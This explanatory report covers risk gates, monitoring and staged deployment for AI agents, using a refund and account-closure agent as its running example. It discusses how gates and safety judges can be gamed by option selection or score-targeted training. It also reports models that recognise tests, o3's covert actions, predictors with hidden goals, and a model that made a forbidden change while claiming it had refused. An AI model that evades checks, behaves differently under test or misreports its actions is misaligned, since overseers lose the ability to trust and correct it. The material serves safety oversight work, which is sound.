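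Closures that a reviewer approves do provide evidence, since each harmless one lowers the second theory's weight by about 10% relative to the first. At an α just below 0.0005, the gate drops the second theory after 29 harmless closures. The rule of three gives about 30, because both methods depend on when 0.9^*n* falls to 5%. So the Bayesian method needs about as much evidence as simple counting to rule out a given rate of harm.

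Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem with harm that nobody records. The true theory predicts when harm happens, and a rival predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, the two theories agree, so the evidence never favours the true one. When the records first miss a harm, the evidence starts to favour the rival, which predicts the records correctly. The company could have this problem with mistaken refunds, which often go unreported. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay plausible until the records first miss a harm. The gate could then block an action that tampers with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

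### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

A critical note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts that the mathematics is correct but objects that the guarantee applies only if one of the theories describes the world well enough to predict harm. The operator must check this assumption to know that the guarantee applies. The note argues that, for an agent in open-ended settings, this check is the safety problem that the guarantee was supposed to solve. It adds that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly.

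I see no simple answer to this objection for a general-purpose agent, but it is weaker for narrow tasks. For refunds, the company could list every rate of harm from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.01%. If refunds have a single fixed rate of harm, one of these would be very close to it. But in such a simple case, counting how many past refunds caused harm works nearly as well.

The mathematics also provides little assurance if the true theory is not among those the gate considers. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the gate gives weight to only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40%. The gate puts almost all its weight on one theory, later puts almost all of it on the other, and keeps switching indefinitely. More generally, with independent data the weight moves to whichever theories best predict the observations. These may still be badly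 wrong about harm, particularly for an action that isn't in the data.

One of the six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list bears directly on the objection. They suggest basing a limit on partial explanations, much as people think through what could go wrong before a risky decision. The gate might then not need a single theory that gets everything right. They propose this as future work and don't prove such a limit, so nobody can rely on it yet.

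Two of the other problems concern speed. The gate has to estimate the weights and find the most pessimistic plausible theory while the agent waits, and Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both. They also want to limit how often the gate blocks harmless actions, perhaps by having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. The last two problems are how to define a harm described in ordinary language precisely enough to give it a probability, and how to allow for errors in the estimates, which an agent might learn to exploit.

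Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the exact weights, so this kind of gate could become safer as AI becomes more powerful. That would help with theories already on the list, but it can't distinguish between two theories that agree on all past data. It helps with a missing theory only if some part of the system can propose new ones.

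### LawZero's Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe Scientist AI, a later design that includes such a part. Several of them work at LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation.

The system's central component is a predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second model, the Explainer, generates other statements that bear on the question. For an account closure, it might generate "this account pays for a relative's phone". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over the possibilities. This method is close to the partial explanations Bengio suggested earlier. It might uncover a failure that nobody on the risk team had listed, but only if the Explainer generates a statement about it.

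The training data must separate claims from facts. If a caller says that an account is hers, the data should record only that she said so. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out what this step must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also rule out any training that rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Such training might teach it to understate a risk to bring about a particular result.

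Before the system acts or answers, its gate uses the predictor to estimate the probability of certain harms if the system goes ahead and if it holds back. The gate converts both probabilities to odds, and the system holds back if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a limit. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.4% therefore counts almost the same as raising it from 1 in a million to 4 in a million. A company that sets its threshold by the cost formula would treat those two cases very differently, so it would also need a limit on the probability itself.

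The gate's estimate is meant to approximate the Bayesian average, not the risk under the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the refund example, that average was 0.87%, despite a 1% chance that most payments would go wrong.

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. To cause serious harm despite the gate, such a predictor would have to understate the risk consistently across many related questions. The theorem shows that training is unlikely to produce one if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them. The paper supports these two assumptions by argument.

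The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such a mistake is the main danger with the first account closure, where the predictor could estimate a low risk because nothing in its data mentioned the old software.

### Adding a margin for unobserved risk

Other researchers have tried to allow for hidden risk without listing theories of the world. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose this rule:

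**Permit an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly ≥ estimated unobserved risk + a safety margin.**

They use "unobserved" to mean risk that the gate can't detect from a single action. They add together three kinds: a change in the agent's usual behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of customers, and a series of harmless-looking steps that cause harm together. They call the rule a design principle, not a theorem, and have written software called RiskGate that applies it.

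In one worked example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below the $5,000 limit for extra approval. After four transfers, the measure of changed behaviour is at about 2% of its alarm level. A separate rule that flags repeated payments just under the limit catches the fifth.

The second example follows 500 loan applications, in which the refusal rate for a minority group would rise from 12% to 38%. RiskGate tightens its settings after 300 applications, about 108 before an ordinary statistical test would detect the difference. It does so because the gap has passed a preset target, but its overall forecast still puts trouble about 1,200 applications away, when the fairness limit is only 181 away.

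Marín and Chaudhary calculated both examples by hand from assumed figures. They also compared the design with 11 published failures of AI agents and judged that it would cover two well, eight partly and one poorly. They haven't measured how many dangerous actions RiskGate stops or how many harmless ones it blocks.

For a new task, the larger problem is that RiskGate estimates unobserved risk from the agent's past behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise when there is little data. They also warn that an attacker who knows the alarm level could stay just below it. A fixed extra margin would make the gate more cautious about the first closure, but the company would have to choose the margin's size without evidence.

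### Tracking hidden sources of risk in CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats risk as hidden in an AI system's data, hardware and models. CENTRY predicts how the system will behave and measures how surprising the actual behaviour is. It then estimates which of the three is responsible and changes how the system uses it.

Their example is an assistant that answers doctors' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies confidently that no special monitoring is needed and cites no source. CENTRY had given such an answer a probability of only 4%, so it flags the reply. It estimates a 97.7% probability of a problem with the data, 1.1% with the hardware and 3.6% with the model. CENTRY then switches off a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives another confident answer.

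Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration, so the example shows how the calculation works but not whether it would find the right cause in practice. CENTRY also reacts after the assistant has replied, which is too late if the first wrong answer does the damage. Surprise is an imperfect sign of danger, because a harmful action that the agent takes regularly would soon stop being surprising.

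CENTRY has the same difficulty with rival explanations as the Bayesian gate. Banerjee and Raju prove that it can separate the sources of risk if each one affects the system's behaviour in a distinguishable way. If bad data and a faulty model would produce the same wrong answers, no one can tell from those answers which is the cause.

The discussion of cases without a clear precedent is brief. In such cases, all three ratings might be moderately high, and CENTRY could respond with an easy, reversible step, such as keeping more detailed logs, while it gathers evidence. For an account closure, these logs would help the company find out what went wrong but wouldn't prevent the harm.

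## Handling a task the record does not cover

An operator who can't put a useful limit on the risk of a new task still has to decide how the gate should handle such tasks. The gate must detect that a task is new, then respond in a way that keeps any harm small and, if possible, produces evidence for the next time.

### Noticing that a task is new

The simplest way to detect a task the record does not cover is to check it against a list of the tools, types of action and software versions in the record. This check flags an agent's first account closure, but it misses new situations that fall under a listed category, such as a refund far larger than any before.

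A distance score can catch some tasks the record does not cover. The gate describes each action by numbers, such as the amount and the age of the account, and measures how far a new action is from the most similar past cases. If it is farther away than 99% of past actions are from their own nearest neighbours, the gate treats it as new. The result depends on which numbers the company includes. If none of them indicates which payment system the agent uses, refunds on a new system will look familiar.

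Another method compares several risk models, each trained on a different random part of the record. Their estimates tend to be close for actions with many similar cases in the record, and often differ for other actions. If the estimates for one action are 0.1%, 0.3% and 9%, the record probably isn't enough to determine its risk. Close estimates are less informative, because the models are all trained on the same record and may share its gaps.

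The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, shows how often new kinds of action will turn up:

**Probability that the next action is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of actions.**

If 60 kinds of action occurred exactly once in a record of 20,000 actions, the probability that the next action is of a kind not in the record is 60 / 20,000, or 0.3%. We can see why by removing one of the 20,000 actions at random and treating it as the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 19,999 only if that kind is one of the 60.

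The company should therefore expect about 3 of the agent's next 1,000 actions to be of new kinds. If its detector flags only 1 in 1,000, the detector is probably missing some. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides actions into kinds. It also assumes that the mix of actions stays the same, so it can't be used to predict what happens after the agent gets a new tool.

### Why no detector works everywhere

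Computer scientists call this problem out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns only from familiar inputs and must then flag inputs from a different source. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar data, gets as close as we like to the best detector of its type, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs look like. They prove that no method can do this in general.

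One reason is that familiar and new requests can look the same. A request for a $290 refund may come from an honest customer or from a fraudster trying a new trick. The best detector treats such requests as familiar if the trick is rare and flags them if it is common. The training data contain only familiar requests, so they can't show how common the trick is.

Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues found that, without overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) used a looser standard, under which the amount of data needed may vary from one situation to another. Several more cases are learnable under that standard, but some cases without overlap remain unlearnable.

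These results rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still work well for a particular job. Fang and colleagues found that detection can be learned when new images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. The company should test its detector on the kinds of novelty it expects. It doesn't need a detector for changes it makes itself, because staff who install a new model or payment system can record the change in the gate's list.

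Recent evidence on whether agents notice such problems themselves is indirect and not encouraging. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study in which agents recognised that they should have declined an irreversible action only after taking it. It also cites a study in which models had to recognise that something in their memory was out of date. The best model was right 55.2% of the time, even when it had retrieved the newer information.

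Wang and colleagues also built a gate that identifies the facts an action depends on and checks some of them. On their main test, it permitted no harmful actions. In tests with unfamiliar tools, loosely worded requests and unfamiliar data formats, it let harmful actions through in 8.2%, 10.1% and 15.2% of cases. The tests also differed in other ways, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

### Five responses

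Once the gate has recognised a new task, it has five main options.

| Response | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None about the outcome | The customer's request goes unmet | No track record can form |
| Ask a person | The outcome, if the person approves | A review and a delay | The person may not understand the task either |
| Gather information | A fact about this case | A search or a question | The check gives a wrong answer or misses the real danger |
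| Use a sandbox or simulation | What the agent does and some of the effects | Building a realistic copy | The copy leaves out something important |
| Do a small, reversible version | Real outcomes on a small scale | Slower service and perhaps some harm | The full action has effects that the small one lacks |

Refusing is safest for a single action, and it is the right permanent answer for anything the company should forbid. As a default for all new tasks, it creates a deadlock. Under the uniform prior, the estimated risk of the first account closure is 50%, so the gate refuses it. The company then learns nothing about how closures turn out, so the estimate stays at 50% and the gate refuses every later closure too.

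Marín and Chaudhary describe a self-reinforcing version of this. A gate with little data about a group of customers sets a stricter threshold for them, blocks more of their requests and counts the blocks as further signs of trouble. The automatic controller in their design can tighten its settings or stop the agent, but it can't loosen them. This prevents an attacker from tricking it into relaxing its limits, but it also means that only a person can end a deadlock.

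Asking a person to approve each account closure can fill the gap in the record, because each approved closure produces an outcome. Staff who have closed accounts for years will know many of the dangers, though not the mistakes this agent tends to make. If the task is new to the whole company, the approver has no track record either, so approval is also a guess. Testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was plain, and the dangers of a new task may be harder to see.

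### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a machine should ask for help. For example, if someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the robot has to find out which one the person means.

KnowNo's language model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The developers calibrate a cut-off beforehand on example instructions for which they know the right action. With 99 examples and a target of 90% success, the right action must score above the cut-off in at least 90 of them. If only one proposed action scores above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. This method limits the risk of failure without anyone having to verify individual actions, as *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains.

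A successor, *LBAP* (2024), also estimates whether an action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its real chance of success.

KnowNo works well for ambiguous instructions of a familiar kind. Its conformal guarantee requires new instructions to be exchangeable with the examples. In a very different kitchen, only one action might score above the cut-off, and it might be the wrong one. The robot would then act without asking for help when it needs help most.

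### When a check is worth its cost

KnowNo's rule for when to ask doesn't take into account how serious a mistake would be. Wang and colleagues make this central. In their example, an agent has a 60-day-old delivery address in its memory, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It should use the address without checking it when sending some printed documents, but for a valuable item it should confirm the address first, and not ship if it can't.

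Their main principle is that a check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a customer wants to close an account, and there is a 5% chance that someone else depends on it. An automatic search for linked services costs 10 cents and gives the right answer 95% of the time. Sending the request to a reviewer costs $2, and the reviewer catches every problem.

The probability of a problem falls from 5% to about 0.28% if the search finds no link, and rises to 50% if it finds one. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

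| Loss if the closure is wrong | Close now | Search first | Go straight to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0.25** | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| $500 | $25.00 | **$1.54** | $2.00 |
| $50,000 | $2,500.00 | $2.10 | **$2.00** |

The search is the cheapest choice for losses between about $6 and $684. For a possible loss of $50,000, a search that finds no link still leaves an expected loss of about $138, so the gate would have to ask the reviewer anyway and the search would waste 10 cents. A perfect search would be worth doing however large the loss.

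Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, each closure they approve that could lose $50,000 still has an expected loss of $138. If they are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is about $650. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a task that is new to the reviewers. When the possible loss is that large, the company may do better to refuse the closure or find a reversible way to do it.

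Wang and colleagues tested their gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools. It permitted every safe action and no harmful ones, and it spent 34% less on checks than a version that did not adapt its checks to earlier results. Checking everything still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, probably because the test included facts that no check covered and checks that gave wrong answers. The gate was less successful in AppWorld, another simulated environment, where it let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 18.9% without a gate, and the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

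For a new task, the 5% and 95% in the example would be guesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can't check a fact that nothing in the system has proposed, such as the existence of a linked service nobody thought of.

### Trying the task in a simulation

The company could let the agent close accounts in a copy of the company's systems. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* points out that a test in a simulator guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes. If the copy left out the old software that stops a relative's payments when an account is closed, the test would not reveal the problem.

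Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain that recreating every outside system to test OpenAI's programming agents is often impractical, but giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So they had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. The second model could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

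A third model compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. Without the extra material, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time. So the simulation looked realistic to a language model, but that doesn't prove real tools would have responded the same way.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

A test with 1,000 requests will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to forecast such failures from near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They measured this probability for each request and studied the highest values. As the number of requests grows, the highest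 probability, *p*, tends to follow a pattern:

**Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by about the same factor.**

Suppose *p* is 0.03% for the riskiest of 100 requests and 0.25% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from about 8 to about 6, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 requests, which makes *p* about 1.1%. For 100,000 requests, *p* will be about 3.4%.

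When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts this precise can warn a developer, but they can't show that an agent meets a threshold of 0.4%. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the probability for each request with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give a particular answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

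In the same study, harmless rewording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Phi-4, a small language model, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A lack of harmful answers to one wording is therefore poor evidence that another wording is safe. The study covered single questions and models that don't reason before answering, so the figures may not apply to agents.

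Newer methods aim to make the sampling more efficient. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate the sampling on partly written answers that look likely to go wrong, so they do not need an altered model.

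To forecast how often a new model would give bad replies after release, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, then counted the bad replies. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The largest error was for replies in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

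Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live service, which OpenAI may be able to fix. Two other limits are harder to overcome. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, and old conversations may not exercise a new model's new abilities. Similarly, if the company replays refund requests, it may not learn how the agent would handle account closures.

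### When a model recognises a test

Tests are also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use than the traditional tests did.

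A model that can recognise a test when asked may work through one without thinking about whether it is a test. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2% of cases in one group of tests for misbehaviour and 26.8% in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced test results.

In one example, OpenAI reported that training meant to stop covert actions by its model o3 cut them from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, but warned that recognition of the tests might have affected the result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a post about the same study, reports that o3 mentioned being in a test in 4.5% of cases after training, up from 2.3%. It says that greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement.

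Suppose an agent recognises 99% of the company's tests and behaves perfectly in them, but causes harm in 1% of all other cases. It would have about a 93% chance of completing 750 test closures without harm, but its rate of harm in real use would be 2.5 times the 0.4% threshold. The company therefore needs some evidence from real closures, which it can collect safely only if early mistakes are easy to reverse.

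### A staged plan for account closures

The company can reduce the cost of early mistakes by suspending each account for 30 days before closing it permanently. Suppose a wrong suspension costs $50, a wrong permanent closure costs $500, and a review costs $2. The thresholds are then 4% for suspensions and 0.4% for permanent closures. By the rule of three, the company needs 75 clean cases for suspensions and 750 for permanent closures.

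| Stage | What the agent may do | Daily limit | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | Propose decisions on 200 old requests, without changing anything | None | Staff can explain every difference from the original decisions |
| 2. Reviewed suspension | Suspend an account after a reviewer approves | 5 | 75 clean cases in a row |
| 3. Reviewed closure | Suspend accounts alone, but close them permanently only after a reviewer approves | 20 | 750 clean permanent closures in a row |
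| 4. Unreviewed closure | Suspend and close accounts alone | 20 | |

A case is clean if the reviewer had no good reason to refuse it and no harm appeared within 30 days. If the company did not count justified refusals against the agent, the record would measure only how safe the agent is with a reviewer. The reviews cost $150 in stage 2 and $1,500 in stage 3. At the maximum daily rate, stage 2 takes about 45 days and stage 3 takes a little over three months.

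The daily limits matter because a customer may take 30 days to notice a mistake. In stage 2, the agent could wrongly suspend up to 150 accounts before the first complaint, at a cost of $7,500. At 20 a day, it could wrongly suspend up to 600, at a cost of $30,000. A company that can't afford that should set a lower limit and accept a longer trial.

A good agent may fail the trial by chance. If its true rate of harm is 0.06%, as the company estimated earlier from known parts, it has about a 64% chance of completing 750 closures without harm. After one harmful closure, the company could extend the trial to about 1,190 closures. Allowing this extension gives an agent whose risk is exactly 0.4% a nearly 8% chance of passing, up from 5%, so the company should decide before the trial whether to allow it.

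The permission should cover only the kinds of account tested in the trial. If the agent has closed only personal accounts, business accounts should start at stage 2. The company should also return to stage 2 if it changes the model or the closure software, or if a closure causes a kind of harm that nobody had listed, such as stopping a relative's payments.

The company should also withdraw the permission if the agent repeatedly causes harm of a familiar kind, for example after two harmful closures in a batch of 200. An agent that causes harm in 0.06% of closures would reach that limit in less than 1% of batches, and one that causes harm in 2% would reach it in about 91%.

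Microsoft recommends a similar progression for programming agents, in which they first propose changes, then merge low-risk ones, and finally release software to a test system. Even in the last phase, they need approval to release it to users. Microsoft reserves full automation for work where failures can be reversed. By that standard, the company should stop at stage 3.

The number of closures also affects whether stage 4 is worthwhile. At 10 closures a month, reaching 750 would take more than six years, and reviews cost only $20 a month, so the company should keep the reviewer. At 20 closures a day, reviews cost about $14,600 a year, and a trial of a few months could pay for itself.

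## Checking the rule once it is running

A risk estimate can be sound when the company permits an agent to act and wrong a few months later. One reason is that the agent influences which actions the gate scores.

### Selection among options

An agent often has several ways to finish a task, and it may propose another when the gate blocks the first. Suppose every option truly carries a 1% risk and the threshold is 0.1%. The estimator's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so estimates of 0.1% and 10% are both common. An option passes wrongly if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens about 16% of the time. If the gate scores 20 options independently, the probability that at least one passes is

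**1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 97%.**

The estimator is as likely to overestimate a risk as to underestimate it, but the agent carries out only an option that passed, and options with underestimated risks are more likely to pass. The true risk is typically more than 60 times the lowest of the 20 estimates.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. If three projects are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the project with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the problem of finding the best option from that of estimating what the chosen one is worth, and shows that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. The second problem applies to a gate, because it needs an estimate of the risk of the action the agent will carry out.

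The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With three options instead of 20, the chance of a wrong pass falls from 97% to about 40%. The company can also have a second estimator score the first option that passes, and escalate if that score is too high. If the two estimators' errors are independent, this second check lowers the chance of a wrong pass with 20 options to about 15%.

Selection leaves two signs in the records: runs of blocked proposals before one passes, and more harm from permitted actions than their scores predicted. In this example, the harm would be at least ten times the predicted amount.

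### Training against the score

Selection can also happen while developers train an agent. If they reward low risk scores, training favours any behaviour that scores low, including harmful behaviour that the estimator misses.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small chat models, using the score of a commercial safety judge, Jev, as the reward. By the paper's main measure, the harm that Jev confidently passed as safe fell in all 11 runs, including from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests in the main run. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the missed harm became a larger share of what remained.

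Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward made the result worse, and missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The model still did better on a public test of harmful requests than before training, so a developer who looked only at that test would have accepted it.

These were chat answers, not agent actions, but the company could cause the same problem without training a model. If staff keep rewording the agent's instructions until the gate escalates fewer refunds, the refunds may have become safer, or only their risk estimates may have fallen. To find out which, staff need outcomes that they didn't use when rewording the instructions.

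A second judge often makes the same mistakes as the first. In one test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30, but would have missed only about 3 or 4 if their errors were independent of Jev's. The 15% in the example above is therefore optimistic if both estimators are language models.

### Errors that copies share

Many copies of one agent can make the same mistake at once. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how closely the errors of identical models agree, and calculated how many independent forecasters they are worth:

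**Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)**

Here *N* is the number of copies and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The measured correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies were worth 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. Using different model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, so ten models were worth about 2.2. The models were small and the questions tested common misconceptions, so the figures may not apply to payments.

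*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Shared information can matter as much as a shared model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated market. When the information was accurate, having more of these traders brought prices closer to the true value. When every trader received the same misleading commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

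For the refund agent, the equivalent of misleading commentary might be a wrong entry in the company's refund policy. A shared error shows up as a cluster of harms with the same cause, often within a few hours. The company can limit the damage by giving a new version or policy to 5 of its 100 copies first. It should also cap the total that all copies can pay out in an hour.

### Thresholds that loosen

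A threshold can loosen without anyone deciding to accept much more risk. Reviewers complain about harmless escalations, a quarter passes without a serious loss, and a manager raises the limit by 25%. If this happens every quarter for three years, a limit of 0.4% becomes 5.8%. Similarly, RATION automatically raises some limits after each intervention within a single task.

Recalculating the cut-off too often can have the same effect. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues found that their selection rule would have lowered the confidence required to skip a second check from 0.93 to 0.86. The change depended on one or two of 100 test items. They kept 0.93 because it still met the original accuracy target.

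A company that recalculates the cut-off every month and adopts only the looser results is again selecting among noisy estimates. If each result has a random error of 20%, the cut-off will be about a third too loose after a year.

A falling share of escalated actions is a warning sign if the mix of requests hasn't changed. The company should keep a record of the cost calculation behind each threshold and raise the threshold only if those costs change. A controller that can only tighten the limit, like the one Marín and Chaudhary designed, doesn't stop a manager from loosening it by hand.

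### Changes of model, tools or users

Tests before an update can't show who will use the new version or how. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, built 272 pairs of simulated deployments to make this point. In each pair, every test result available before release was identical, but one deployment was safe and the other later harmed a group of users. Any rule based only on those tests must approve both deployments equally often. This gives a minimum error:

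**Larger of the two error rates ≥ (1 − share left undecided) / 2**

If the rule leaves 20% of cases undecided, it must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two situations. Behera and Payal designed the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the result doesn't show how common such updates are in practice.

The proposed solution is to collect new outcomes for each group of users after the update. The monitor approves the update only when the upper limit on harm is below the threshold for every group. In a harder test, the monitor could reliably separate safe from harmful updates in only 4 of 18 settings, even with 20,000 outcomes. Rare groups and missing outcomes made it slower.

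The test used a threshold of 15%. For its refund threshold of 0.4%, the company would need nearly a million outcomes without harm under the same formula, because the formula uses a general-purpose limit that is very loose for rare events. Under the rule of three, it would need only 750, provided it fixes that number beforehand and checks the results only once.

One clean run of a risky task is very weak evidence that a new model can do it safely. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models 2,128 times on simulated office work and found no task on which a model did damage in every run. In the larger of two groups of tests, a single run would have missed a damaging combination of model and task about 80% of the time. The most capable model damaged records in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A tester needs about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage that happens at this rate.

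The checks after a change depend on what changed:

| Change | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Agent's model or instructions | Replay old requests, run risky tasks repeatedly and put the agent back under review |
| Tool or company software | Rehearse on a copy, then review the actions that use it |
| Risk estimator | Rescore the labelled actions and check that the old cut-off still meets its target |
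| Customers or attackers | Start a new count of outcomes and take a larger audit sample |

Rescoring can be cheap. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to rescore 4,324 items with the new version of Jev, which still missed 29 harmful answers, compared with 30 for the old version. The company should also record which model version handled each action, because a supplier may update a model even when the company has changed nothing.

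### Audit samples

The main routine check is to investigate a random sample of permitted actions. Suppose the company investigates 60 refunds a week. If a fault makes 2% of refunds harmful, the first week's sample has a 70% chance of including at least one harmful refund. At a harm rate of 0.4%, the chance is 21%, so lower harm rates take longer to detect. A year of samples with no harmful refunds would put the upper limit on the harm rate at about 0.1%.

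The reviewers should look at the payment and account records, not just the agent's summary. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Reviewers also need to know the state of the company's systems when the agent acted. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) puts 100 of its 154 main test cases in a category where the risk depends on that state.

Using a model for the whole audit would save money but could give a misleading total. When people checked answers that Jev had passed and another model had flagged, they judged only 13.3% to be harmful. Mixing a few known harmful cases into the sample would show how many the human reviewers miss.

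The company should also sample the blocked actions, whose outcomes it never sees. In an audit of a marketing agent, *LatentRiskBench* replayed flagged actions in an isolated environment. If a similar replay shows that nearly all the blocked actions would have been harmless, the gate may be too strict.

### An alarm

Suppose the company predicted 4 harmful refunds in its next 20,000 and found 10. If the prediction was right and the harms were independent, the probability of 10 or more is about 0.8%. The company then compares predicted and observed harms for each kind of refund:

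| Kind of refund | Number | Predicted harms | Observed harms | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older accounts | 19,000 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| New accounts | 1,000 | 3 | 9 | 0.4% |
| *All refunds* | *20,000* | *4* | *10* | *0.8%* |

Of the refunds to new accounts, 0.9% were harmful, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.7%. A company that looked only at the total might do nothing, because the overall rate is 0.05%, still far below the threshold of 0.4%. The company should send refunds to new accounts to reviewers while it looks for the cause. Reviewing 1,000 of them costs $2,000, compared with a loss of $4,500 from the nine harmful ones. The company should also check whether one fraudster was behind several of the harmful refunds.

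The alarm doesn't prove that anything changed, because the prediction of 4 came from only four earlier harms and could easily have been too low. If the true rate was the same in both periods, 10 or more of the 14 harms would fall in the second period about 9% of the time. The decision about new accounts is the same either way, because the two periods together give 12 harmful refunds in 2,000, or 0.6%.

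An alarm set at 10 harms will also miss many real changes. If the expected number doubled from 4 to 8, the alarm would go off only 28% of the time.

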